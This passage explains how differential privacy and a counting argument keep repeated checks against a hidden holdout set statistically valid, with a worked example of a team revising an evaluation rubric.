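The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, explains that both this technique and description length are covered by a single measure of how much an analysis reveals about its data. The measure adds up over successive rounds, so an analyst can choose each question after seeing earlier answers.

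The reusable holdout suits large datasets. With 50 hidden answers, one verdict changes a pass rate by 2 points, and noise that hides a single verdict would also hide most real improvements. With 5,000, one verdict changes the rate by 0.02 points, so far less noise is enough to hide it.

A small team can use the counting argument. Suppose it writes and revises a rubric using one set of outputs, and a colleague holds 500 others. The team asks four times whether a revision scored higher on the hidden outputs, and the colleague answers only yes or no. Four replies can lead to at most 16 different final rubrics, so the error bound on the final score is 8 points, compared with 6 if the team had made no earlier checks on the hidden set. Dividing the 500 outputs into five batches of 100, one for each of the four checks and one for the final score, would give a bound of 14 points. The 8-point bound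 doesn't hold if the team reads even one hidden output, because its text can reveal far more than four yes-or-no replies.
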